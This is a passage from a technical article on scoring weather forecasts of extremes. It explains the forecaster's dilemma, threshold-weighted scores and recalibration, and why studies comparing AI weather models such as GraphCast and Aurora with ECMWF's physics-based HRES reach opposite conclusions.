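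| HRRR 7 × 9, GraphCast 1 | 21 × 27 km | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only |
| HRRR 21 × 27, GraphCast 3 × 3 | 63 × 81 km | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only |

GraphCast's clear lead for extreme rain in the first row is misleading. It predicted heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it, while HRRR predicted it about as often as it was observed. Averaging HRRR over blocks of 7 by 9 cells made its heavy rain rarer too, but not nearly as rare as GraphCast's, so GraphCast's larger grid cells explain only part of its shortage of heavy rain. HRRR scored worse point by point largely because it predicted intense rain but often put it in slightly the wrong place.

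HRRR's advantage in extreme rain was brief. At the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better only at six hours and only with the largest neighbourhood. Loveday and Hertneky suggest that this advantage may come from the radar data in HRRR's starting state. They also adjusted both models' rainfall amounts to fit the gauges, to test how well each could tell heavy rain from lighter rain once its usual biases were removed. HRRR again led at six hours. From 24 hours on, GraphCast was ahead with the largest neighbourhood, but the difference was not statistically significant.

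The middle row of the table favours HRRR in one respect, because it compares 63 HRRR values, which can express uncertainty, with a single GraphCast value. The last row is fairer because it compares 567 HRRR values with nine from GraphCast. It still reflects the difference in grid spacing, which Loveday and Hertneky intended because they wanted to score the forecasts as a meteorologist would use them. Testing which model is better at the same spatial scale would require putting both on a common grid and comparing them with rainfall averaged over similar areas.

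## Weighting extremes without rewarding false alarms

Counts of hits and false alarms ignore the size of an error, and an average over all cases consists mostly of ordinary weather. To measure how large a model's errors are in storms, an evaluator might average the squared errors over only the cases in which a storm occurred. This outcome-weighted mean squared error leaves out false alarms, so a model can get an excellent score by always forecasting storms.

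### Scoring only the days with storms

Suppose a town has 80 settled days and 20 unsettled days. Gusts reach 10 m/s on every settled day. On half of the unsettled days a storm brings gusts of 30 m/s, and on the other half gusts reach only 10 m/s. Forecasters can tell in advance that a day will be unsettled, but not whether a storm will come.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all 100 days | Mean squared error, 10 storm days |
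|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s on unsettled days, 10 m/s on settled days | 20 | 100 |
| 30 m/s on unsettled days, 10 m/s on settled days | 40 | 0 |
| 10 m/s every day | 40 | 400 |
| 30 m/s every day | 360 | 0 |

Over all 100 days, the first forecast has the lowest error, because 20 m/s is the mean of the possible outcomes on an unsettled day. On the storm days alone, a forecast of 30 m/s every day gets a perfect score, even though nine out of ten of the storms it predicts do not occur.

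The algebra that made the mean the best forecast under ordinary squared error explains this result. Let *t* be the threshold for an extreme and *m* the mean of *Y* in the cases where *Y* exceeds *t*. Then

E[(*x* − *Y*)² | *Y* > *t*] = (*x* − *m*)² + Var(*Y* | *Y* > *t*)

The best forecast is *m*, the average extreme, whether the probability of an extreme is 50% or 0.1%, because that probability doesn't appear in the formula.

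In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem and showed that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can rank a deliberately bad forecast above a perfect one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a third of the variance was predictable. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, a second forecaster always said 0, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.67, compared with 0.99 for the second forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lowest, at 1.61, compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 4.30 for the second.

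The ranking reversed because so much of the outcome was unpredictable. When Lerch and colleagues made most of it predictable, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases. In weather forecasting, scoring only the extreme cases should therefore distort comparisons more at ten days ahead than at one. This scoring favours any model that predicts extremes more often, whether or not its developers meant to exploit it.

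Selecting cases by outcome also makes an unbiased forecast look biased. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that checks its sales forecast only on days when it sells out of strawberries by midday. On those days the forecast will nearly always have been too low, even if the shop's forecasts are right on average. In the windy town, the forecast of 20 m/s is 10 m/s too low on every storm day and 10 m/s too high on all the remaining unsettled days.

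Scoring forecasts only on extreme cases can give absurd results. Lerch and colleagues compared four economic models' forecasts of American inflation. When they scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, about a tenth of the total, all four models seemed to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

### Selecting cases by the forecast

An evaluator could instead select the cases in which a model forecast an extreme. This is a sound way to check one model for bias, but a risky way to compare two. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that uses squared error to compare two rainfall forecasting systems, A and B. B's operators see A's forecast before issuing their own.

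If the agency scores only the hours when either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B's operators can add an hour to the comparison by forecasting exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast. If the agency also scores hours when at least 20 mm fell, they can forecast 19.9 mm in the remaining hours, since those will count only if the rain turns out to be heavy. Scoring only the hours when A forecasts at least 20 mm prevents B's operators from doing this, but A can then avoid all comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

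### Scores that reward honest forecasts

Statisticians have precise terms for scores that don't create such incentives. A scoring function *s*(*x*, *y*) is the penalty for forecasting a single value *x* when *y* occurs. It is consistent for the mean if, whatever the distribution of *Y*, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the mean *μ*:

E[*s*(*μ*, *Y*)] ≤ E[*s*(*x*, *Y*)] for every *x*

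A scoring function is strictly consistent for a statistic, such as the mean, if forecasting that statistic gives a lower expected penalty than any other forecast. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean and absolute error is consistent for the median, so neither score is right for every purpose. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains that forecasters can choose the best single value only if they know the score in advance.

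For a forecast of a whole probability distribution, the corresponding term is a proper scoring rule. Let *S*(*F*, *y*) be the penalty for forecasting the distribution *F* when *y* occurs. The rule is proper if forecasters who believe that *G* is the right distribution can't lower their expected penalty by reporting a different one:

E[*S*(*G*, *Y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*F*, *Y*)] for every *F*, when *Y* follows *G*

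Scoring only the extremes breaks both conditions. On an unsettled day in the town, a forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is 50% would get the best expected score by reporting 100%. More generally, Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Forecasters then score best, on average, by multiplying their honest probabilities by the same weight and rescaling them to add up to 1.

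### The threshold-weighted squared error

Taggart found a way to emphasise extremes while keeping the score consistent. The method starts from a general recipe for scores that are consistent for the mean. Take any curve *φ* that bends upwards or is straight, and let

*s*(*x*, *y*) = *φ*(*y*) − *φ*(*x*) − *φ*′(*x*)(*y* − *x*)

This is the height of the curve above its tangent at *x*, measured at the point *y*. With *φ*(*u*) = *u*², it is the ordinary squared error. Taggart's version uses a curve that is flat below the threshold *t* and equals (*u* − *t*)² above it. If (*z*)₊ means *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, the threshold-weighted squared error is

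*s*(*x*, *y*) = (*y* − *t*)₊² − (*x* − *t*)₊² − 2(*y* − *x*)(*x* − *t*)₊

The formula has a simpler form for each of the four outcomes of a yes-or-no forecast.

| Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Hit | (*x* − *y*)² |
| Miss | (*y* − *t*)² |
| False alarm | (*x* − *t*)² + 2(*x* − *t*)(*t* − *y*) |
| Correct negative | 0 |

The average covers all cases, including those without an extreme. With a gale threshold of 17 m/s, the mean forecast for the town scores 15.1, 30 m/s on unsettled days scores 35.1, 10 m/s every day scores 16.9, and 30 m/s every day scores 315.9. The mean forecast is again the best, and forecasting 30 m/s every day is by far the worst.

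The score penalizes a false alarm more than a miss when the forecast and the observation lie on opposite sides of the threshold, each at distance *d* from it. The penalty is *d*² for a miss and *d*² + 2*d* × *d* = 3*d*² for a false alarm. With a threshold of 17 m/s and *d* = 5 m/s, forecasting 12 m/s when 22 m/s occurs gives a penalty of 25, and forecasting 22 m/s when 12 m/s occurs gives 75. The ordinary squared error is 100 in both cases. It is the sum of this score and a second score for the region below the threshold, which gives the miss 75 and the false alarm 25.

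Taggart's interpretation of the score in terms of decisions explains the difference. Each of many hypothetical investors can pay a fixed cost to receive an income equal to the wind speed, and invests if the forecast is higher than that cost. The score is proportional to the money they lose or fail to gain because of a wrong forecast, averaged over all costs above the threshold. In the example, the investors with costs between 17 and 22 make the wrong decision in both cases. They fail to gain between 0 and 5 after the miss but lose between 5 and 10 after the false alarm, which is three times as much on average.

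Few people who need storm warnings face choices like these. Biegert and colleagues caution that the factor of three comes from the score, not from real costs, and that the score may not suit users for whom a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm. The factor gives a forecaster who knows the probabilities no reason to forecast less than the mean, but it does matter for models that predict one possible outcome instead of the mean. In the town, forecasting 30 m/s on unsettled days has the same ordinary squared error as forecasting 10 m/s every day, but about twice the threshold-weighted error, even though only the first approach identifies the dangerous days.

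The score also fails to discourage blurry forecasts. When the mean is below the threshold, every forecast below the threshold is equally good. For the storm that was equally likely to strike any of three cells, the expected threshold-weighted error is 56 for both the smooth forecast of 14 m/s and a forecast of no storm. It is 63 for a forecast of 18 m/s everywhere and 139 for the sharp guess. Biegert and colleagues therefore say that the score arguably still favours AI models trained on squared error.

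The score shows where in the range of outcomes a model makes its errors. Taggart simulated two systems with mean squared errors of 4.14 and 4.02, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first system had an error of 3.53 above a threshold of 10 and 0.61 below it, while the second had 1.36 above and 2.65 below. A user concerned with high values should clearly choose the second system, but the overall score would not have shown this. The weight can also rise gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping at the threshold. For daily rain in Sydney, Taggart increased it between 35.8 and 42.2 mm.

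### Weighting probability forecasts

A forecaster who gives probabilities doesn't have to choose between the mean and one possible outcome. The simplest score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 20% forecast of a gale scores 0.64 if the gale comes and 0.04 if it doesn't. The score is proper, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% does best on average by forecasting 20%.

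CRPS, the usual score for ensembles, adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds. Let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability that the wind will be no stronger than *z*, and let 1{*y* ≤ *z*} be 1 if the observed wind *y* is no stronger than *z* and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

On an unsettled day in the town, the honest forecast gives 10 m/s and 30 m/s a 50% probability each. For every threshold between those speeds, the Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the storm comes. These thresholds span 20 m/s, so the CRPS is 20 × 0.25 = 5 m/s.

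The threshold-weighted CRPS includes a weight *w*(*z*) inside the integral:

twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

To score gales, an evaluator can set *w* to 1 above 17 m/s and to 0 below it. Only the range from 17 to 30 m/s then counts, so the honest forecast scores 13 × 0.25 = 3.25 m/s. The evaluator can get the same result by replacing every forecast and observed value below 17 m/s with 17 m/s and then calculating the ordinary CRPS.

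The weight depends on the threshold *z*, not on what happened, which keeps the score proper. A forecaster who is certain of 30 m/s scores 0 if the storm comes and 13 if it doesn't, or 6.5 on average. Being certain of 10 m/s also gives 6.5 on average. A confident miss and a confident false alarm receive the same penalty under this score, unlike under the threshold-weighted squared error.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score put the three forecasters back in the right order for the highest 5% of outcomes. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the one who always gave the long-term distribution 0.019, and the extremist 0.575. The first two scores are so close because even the perfect forecaster could know little about extremes in that setup, and the difference could easily go undetected in a short test.

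In a small sample, the wrong forecast can score better. Suppose the chance of a gale is 1% every day, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0%. Over 50 independent days, there is a 61% chance of no gale, in which case the forecaster who said 0% gets the better score. Lerch and colleagues found the same effect with samples of 100 cases from a distribution in which very high values were fairly common. As they raised the threshold, the weighted scores increasingly favoured a forecast that understated the probability of such values.

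They also tested whether weighted scores identify the better of two forecasts more reliably than unweighted ones, and found no consistent advantage. The reason to use a weighted score is that it focuses the evaluation on extremes, but an evaluator still needs enough extreme events for the result to be reliable.

### Turning single forecasts into probabilities

Many AI and physics-based models still produce only single forecasts. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, propose converting these to probabilities in the same way for every model before scoring them, for two main reasons. A score chosen in advance can favour AI models, because their developers can train them on it. Weather services also normally correct a physics-based model's output statistically before publishing it, whereas most comparisons use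 the raw output.

The conversion uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of exceeding any given value. Suppose a model forecasts 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 m/s on five days, and gales occur on the third and fifth, so the observed frequencies are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The fourth day violates this assumption because its forecast is higher than the third day's but no gale followed. The method averages those two days, giving gale probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Repeating this for every wind-speed threshold gives a full probability distribution for each day.

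This model never forecast a gale, so its probability of detection is 0. But its higher forecasts tended to precede gales, and the recalibrated probabilities use that information. The potential CRPS is the average CRPS of the recalibrated forecasts.

Gneiting and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 simulated cases with four forecasts based on the same information. The forecasts were the mean of the possible outcomes, their median, their 90th percentile, and the underlying state of the weather. Their root mean squared errors ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, but all four had a potential CRPS of 3.52. Any change to a forecast that keeps the cases in the same order, such as making every wind 20% weaker, leaves potential CRPS unchanged.

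*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026) extends the method to extremes by replacing the CRPS with the threshold-weighted version. When the threshold varies from month to month, the method subtracts it from both the forecast and the observation so the same rule applies to every case. The paper's results were more favourable to AI models than those of studies that scored only observed records.

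### What recalibration leaves out

Like SEDI after recalibration, the potential CRPS does not penalize bias. A forecaster who has learned that a gale often follows when a model predicts 14 m/s can still issue a warning, but an automatic system that closes a bridge when the forecast reaches 17 m/s will leave it open. Gneiting and colleagues consider it better in principle to choose a score in advance, and propose the potential CRPS for comparisons where doing so would give some models an unfair advantage.

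The method also fits the probabilities to the same cases it scores, so the result is somewhat optimistic. To test how much of the potential score a real service could achieve, the June 2026 paper fitted the conversion to probabilities using Pangu-Weather and HRES forecasts from 2018 and 2019, then applied it to their 2020 forecasts. The two models' ranking stayed largely the same for the hottest, coldest and other extreme 1% of values, but the gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds.

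In real use, the conversion fails for record-breaking events. It can assign probability only to values in the data used to fit it, so if those data are part of the archive that defines the record, the probability of breaking the record is always zero. Every model then gets the same score, the amount by which the observation exceeded the old record.

Each grid point has its own conversion, which uses only the forecast at that point, so the score can't show whether a model's storms have a realistic shape. Unlike Loveday and Hertneky's neighbourhood method, it also gives no credit for a storm forecast one cell away from where it occurred.

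Even after recalibration, a forecast of one realistic outcome can score worse than a forecast of the mean. Suppose a third forecaster in the windy town picks one possible outcome at random on each unsettled day, forecasting 30 m/s on ten of them and 10 m/s on the other ten. Storms follow half of the 30 m/s forecasts. The other five storms come on days with a forecast of 10 m/s, which recalibration can't separate from the 80 settled days. Above 17 m/s, this forecaster's potential CRPS is 0.94 m/s, compared with 0.65 m/s for the mean forecast, because no correction can recover the information lost by picking one outcome. HRES forecasts resemble such picks, so part of an AI model's lead on this score may come from predicting an average.

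### Miscalibration and discrimination

Recalibration also makes it possible to split a score into parts and see why one model did better than another. The evaluator calculates the score three times: for the original forecasts, for the recalibrated ones, and for a constant forecast of the average outcome. Then

score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the constant forecast's score, so it measures how well the model distinguishes between cases. Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the original forecasts' score. For the town, where the uncertainty is 36, ordinary squared error splits as follows.

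| Forecast | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s on unsettled days, 10 m/s on settled days | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| 30 m/s on unsettled days, 10 m/s on settled days | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| 10 m/s every day | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 m/s every day | 360 | 324 | 0 |

Two of these forecasts score 40 for opposite reasons. The forecast of 30 m/s on unsettled days contains all the available information but exaggerates the expected wind. The forecast of 10 m/s every day is nearly right on average but does not distinguish dangerous days from safe ones. A simple correction would halve the first forecast's error but barely improve the second.

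Biegert and colleagues applied the same split to the threshold-weighted squared error, where miscalibration reflects only forecasts of extremes. They point out that this miscalibration term tests mean forecasts. A model like HRES, which predicts one possible outcome, will therefore look miscalibrated even if it produces storms as often as the atmosphere does. The split doesn't work for the outcome-weighted error, because a model would have to predict an extreme every time to count as calibrated. For the potential CRPS, miscalibration is zero by construction, so the score measures only discrimination.

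### The far tail

No such score can answer some questions about extremes. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that no scoring function is strictly consistent for certain features of the far end of a distribution. These include the strongest possible gust and the extreme value index, which describes how quickly the probability of a gust falls as its strength increases.

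The strongest possible gust shows why. Suppose it is 40 m/s in climate A and 60 m/s in climate B, and the weather comes from B with a small probability *λ* and otherwise from A. The strongest possible gust is then 60 m/s however small *λ* is, so under a strictly consistent score, the answer 60 would always need a better expected score than the answer 40. But each answer's expected score is a weighted average of its expected scores in the two climates. In A alone, 40 has the better expected score, so if *λ* is small enough, 40 also has the better weighted average, even though the correct answer is 60.

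Asking for a full probability distribution doesn't solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb show that under any proper scoring rule, weighted or not, a forecast with a completely different tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Suppose gusts never exceed 40 m/s, and a forecaster gives the correct distribution except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 m/s. This error worsens the expected CRPS by at most a millionth of a metre per second. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore warns that two forecasts with similar expected scores can have different tails.

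The proof doesn't affect scores for forecasting whether wind speed will exceed a stated threshold, such as 30 m/s, if the test contains enough cases. But it means that a good average score on winds above 30 m/s is weak evidence of how well a model would forecast a gust of 60 m/s that nobody has yet recorded.

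## Why comparisons of AI and physics-based models disagree

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether AI models forecast extremes better than physics-based ones, even though most took their forecasts from the same WeatherBench 2 archive. Much of the disagreement comes from the scores they chose, and some comes from what they counted as an extreme and which data they treated as the truth.

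### Three studies with different answers

The first large comparison mostly favoured the AI models. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, used 702 forecasts from 2020 by GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES. All three models started from ECMWF's operational analysis and were scored against ERA5 on a 1.5-degree grid. Over all cases, GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES in every region and at every lead time. Its global error for wind speed one day ahead was 0.65 m/s, compared with 0.75 m/s for HRES. At ten days the errors were 2.89 and 3.01 m/s, a smaller relative gap.

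They then calculated RMSE over only the most extreme 5% of observed values. Worldwide, GraphCast still beat HRES on cold, heat and wind at most lead times. Pangu-Weather was better than HRES on heat up to three days ahead and worse on heat and wind at longer lead times. Results varied a good deal by region. GraphCast led in the tropics for every kind of extreme, while HRES beat both AI models on heat in North America and East Asia. Olivetti and Messori suggest that the AI models lack information that matters in those two regions, such as how dry the soil is. When they kept only the most extreme 1%, the results for heat and wind mostly held, but GraphCast did noticeably worse on cold.

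This was a fairly mild test, because Olivetti and Messori pooled all the places and times in a region and took the top or bottom 5%, so an ordinary July afternoon in the Sahara could count as extreme heat. A model that forecasts the average of the possible outcomes loses little accuracy in such a case, because the outcome is close to normal for the place. Olivetti and Messori suspect that much of the coldest 1% came from Antarctica, where the AI models are weak. When they set a separate threshold for each grid point instead, HRES and the AI models performed more alike. Each point then had only 36 cases, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

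Even in this study, the AI models forecast extremes that were too weak. Five days ahead, both models' forecasts of the hottest values in North America were about 2 degrees too low on average. HRES came closest overall to the range of extremes in ERA5.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked at much rarer events and got the opposite result. They counted a case whenever the temperature or wind speed in a quarter-degree land grid cell outside Antarctica broke the 1979–2017 ERA5 record for that cell and calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Across all of that year's weather, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models beat it on wind. On the records alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and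 wind at nearly every lead time.

The result was the same in 2018, a year with a different pattern of Pacific Ocean temperatures, and when Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest record in each cell and month. The AI models also forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. This underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the observed value exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. In a press release from KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

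Two months later, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* again favoured the AI models. It used the same 702 starting times, grid and reference data as Olivetti and Messori, but converted every forecast to probabilities before scoring it. It reports that GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records of pressure, temperature, wind and rain at every lead time considered. For values above the local 99th percentile, FuXi was the best model in 28% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%. Starting from ERA5 helped the AI models in the main comparison, but a check against ECMWF's own analysis gave broadly similar results.

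| Study | Extremes | Grid | Reference data | Cases scored | Mostly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti and Messori | Top 5% and 1% of pooled values | 1.5° | ERA5 | Observed extremes | GraphCast |
| Zhang and colleagues | Local monthly records | 0.25° | ERA5 for AI models, HRES-fc0 for HRES | Observed records | HRES |
| *Towards Fair Comparisons* | Local percentiles and records | 1.5° | ERA5 | All, after recalibration | GraphCast and FuXi |

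The first two studies both scored only the extremes that occurred, so the forecaster's dilemma affects both and can't by itself explain why they disagree. It matters more for the disagreement between the second study and the third, which scored every case.

### The same records under different scores

In October 2026, Biegert and colleagues tested whether one set of forecasts could give both answers, depending on the score. The team included Sebastian Lerch, who had helped name the forecaster's dilemma, and Zhang. They compared Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora with HRES, using forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022 at lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. All four models started from ECMWF's operational analysis, which was also the reference for scoring them. The events were again values that broke a quarter-degree grid cell's record for that month in ERA5 data from 1979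 to 2017, and the main results again covered land outside Antarctica.

| Score for records | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on observed records only | HRES, generally at all lead times | Pangu-Weather |
| Threshold-weighted potential CRPS | HRES at short lead times, often Aurora or GraphCast later | Pangu-Weather |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | Aurora | HRES at longer lead times |

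The first row reproduces the main finding of Zhang and colleagues. The second row is close to the result of *Towards Fair Comparisons*. Under the last score, HRES was considerably worse than every AI model at longer lead times. The forecasts, events and reference data were the same throughout.

The counts of hits and errors show why. The table below pools all five lead times. The CSI column is not in the paper but is calculated from its published miss rates and false alarm ratios.

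| Records | Model | Missed | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 0.27 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 | 0.26 |
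| Cold | Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.04 |

For every 100 cases of record heat that occurred, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 were correct and 99 were false alarms. Aurora forecast only 38, of which 27 were correct and 11 were false alarms. A score computed only on the 100 real cases leaves out all 99 of HRES's false alarms.

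The threshold-weighted squared error has the opposite tendency, since it penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. HRES forecast almost exactly the right number of wind records, so it had about as many false alarms as misses, but the false alarms contributed 77% of its error under this score and the misses only 15%. For heat, false alarms made up 86% of HRES's error. Misses were the largest source of Aurora's error for all three kinds of record.

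Pangu-Weather missed nearly all the cold and wind records and was generally the worst model when only observed records counted. Yet at longer lead times it often had a lower threshold-weighted error than both HRES and GraphCast. A model that hardly ever forecasts a record is penalized for few false alarms, so anyone who used this score alone might choose a model that would almost never warn of a record.

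Biegert and colleagues then split the threshold-weighted error into discrimination and miscalibration. Discrimination was similar for all four models, though somewhat worse for Pangu-Weather. Miscalibration differed much more, and for HRES it rose steeply with lead time. On this evidence, the models are roughly equally good at identifying days that might bring a record, and differ mainly in how often and how strongly they forecast one. However, the miscalibration term penalizes HRES for not forecasting the mean.

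Miscalibration made up at least 85% of every model's squared error for observed records, and about 95% at ten days. To be calibrated for this score, a model must predict a record every time, so the score mostly measures how close a model comes to doing that.

The results over land don't hold for the whole globe. When Biegert and colleagues included the oceans and Antarctica, HRES's frequency bias for heat records fell from 1.52 to 0.36, and HRES missed 84% of these records. In this global comparison, Aurora had a lower error than HRES at every lead time, even on observed heat records. The published ratios imply that land contributed at most a quarter of the heat records in the global table, since otherwise HRES would have forecast more records over land than worldwide. The global figures for heat therefore mostly reflect the air over the sea.

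The study covers one year, and its confidence intervals are calculated as if errors at neighbouring places and times were independent. Biegert and colleagues point out that the real uncertainty is larger. Small differences between models may not be meaningful, but the difference between frequency biases of 1.52 and 0.38 is large.

### Where CSI falls in this dispute

HRES has the highest CSI for all three kinds of record over land. This agrees with the ranking from the score that leaves out false alarms, rather than the one that penalizes them heavily. CSI does count false alarms, but it gives them the same weight as misses, and HRES's extra hits raised its CSI more than its extra false alarms lowered it. Its lead is narrow for heat (0.27 against 0.24 for Aurora) and very large for wind (0.23 against 0.09).

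Subtracting chance hits would not change this ranking much. Based on Wessel and colleagues' count of heat records over land in 2022, from the same analysis, records occurred in roughly 0.3% of cases. Warning of a record every time would give a CSI of about 0.003, so all these models are far better than chance.

The frequency biases are a better reason for caution, because Aurora forecast so few records that its CSI would probably rise if a lower forecast temperature counted as a record. To match the observed number of heat records, Aurora would need to issue 62 more warnings for every 100 records. Its CSI would overtake HRES's if about 15 of those 62, or a quarter, were right. Aurora's existing heat warnings were right 71% of the time. The extra ones would be less reliable, but it seems plausible that a quarter of them would be right.

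The same calculation gives about a third for cold and a third for wind. For wind, however, Aurora would have to issue more than six times as many warnings as it did, and it is much less likely that a third of those would be right. HRES's lead in CSI for heat may therefore come mostly from forecasting records more often, but that explanation is less plausible for its lead in wind.

Over the whole globe, the same calculation gives HRES a CSI of 0.13 for heat, 0.19 for cold and 0.37 for wind, compared with 0.11, 0.15 and 0.34 for Aurora. HRES still scores higher than Aurora, but GraphCast matches HRES on heat, and Aurora's deficit for wind is small globally but large over land. A ranking by CSI for wind records would therefore depend heavily on whether the evaluator included the sea.

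### Averaging explains only part of the gap

According to Biegert and colleagues, the AI models do badly on observed records because their training leads them to forecast the mean or median of the possible outcomes. This explains the counts, since an average rarely exceeds a record. It also explains why HRES does badly under threshold-weighted squared error. In the earlier example of the windy town, picking one possible outcome at random on each unsettled day gives a threshold-weighted error of 26.0, compared with 15.1 for forecasting the mean and 16.9 for never forecasting a storm.

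But averaging doesn't explain why HRES has a lower squared error on the observed records. On the town's ten storm days, the random picker forecasts 30 m/s five times and 10 m/s five times, which averages to 20 m/s, the same as the mean forecast. The picker's mean squared error on those days is 200, twice the mean forecast's 100, so a realistic forecast scores worse than a blurred one even when only storm days count.

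This holds generally. Let *μ* be the mean of the possible outcomes, *Y* the outcome and *Z* a forecast drawn at random from the same possibilities. Once we know what information was available beforehand, *Z* reveals nothing more about *Y*. For any threshold *t*, therefore,

E[*Z* | *Y* > *t*] = E[*μ* | *Y* > *t*]

On average, a realistic single forecast falls short of the records by as much as a perfect mean forecast does, and its errors vary more. So HRES must have had some other advantage over the AI models.

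One explanation is that HRES forecasts were too warm over land, with 52% too many heat records. This bias improves a score that is limited to observed records. It can't explain the results for cold and wind, where HRES forecast about the right number of records.

Another reason is the reference data. HRES-fc0 contains far more records than ERA5 when both are judged against ERA5 thresholds. Zhang and colleagues counted 338,235 wind records in HRES-fc0 for 2020, more than six times as many as in ERA5, and 109,155 cold records, more than three times as many. They think its finer grid may be the reason. Suppose a mountain ridge is always windier in HRES-fc0 because the finer grid represents the ridge better. An ordinary gale there can then break the ERA5 record. HRES will usually forecast that gale correctly because it represents the ridge in the same way, while an AI model trained on ERA5 will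 not.

Pangu-Weather's results fit this explanation well. Its operational version starts from HRES-fc0 but had no further training on it, and it missed far more cold records than GraphCast and Aurora, which had that training. The main comparison by Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against HRES-fc0 and the AI models against ERA5, so HRES and the AI models were also scored on different events. In a separate test, they scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on the same HRES-fc0 records as HRES. HRES still did better, but its own grid had helped define those records. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the choice of reference alone could reverse the ranking for temperature records.

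The third possibility, which Zhang and colleagues favour, is that neural networks have trouble predicting values beyond those in their training data. The steady growth of the shortfall with the size of the record is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. On days that turn out 10 degrees above normal, perfect mean forecasts will average 8.1 degrees above normal, a shortfall of 1.9. On days 15 degrees above normal, the shortfall is 2.9. The shortfall grows in proportion to the extreme even though nothing caps the forecasts.

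HRES's much smaller shortfall, measured in the same way, is more telling. Averaging blurs AI forecasts more as lead time increases, so if it were the main cause, HRES's advantage on records should grow with lead time. Zhang and colleagues instead found that the advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. Difficulty predicting unfamiliar values could produce that pattern, and so could scoring against a reference that resembles HRES. Biegert and colleagues also found that HRES was the most informative model on records at short lead times, even after recalibration.

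Other research on how well AI models forecast unfamiliar weather has had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which GraphCast predicted the 2024 rain in Dubai well even though it was unprecedented there, perhaps because the model had trained on similar weather from other regions. In another study they cite, FourCastNet forecast strong tropical cyclones much better when its training data contained such storms.

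Wessel and colleagues found that in cases of record heat in 2022, HRES was warmer than the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. They attribute this to HRES being a single physical forecast that doesn't shrink towards the mean. But a randomly chosen member of a good ensemble is also a single physical forecast, and it would be above the mean only about half the time, whether or not a record followed. HRES must have been generally warmer than the ensemble or had better information about those days. The ensemble's grid was coarser than HRES's at the time, which could have contributed to either.

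### Two checks against the forecaster's dilemma

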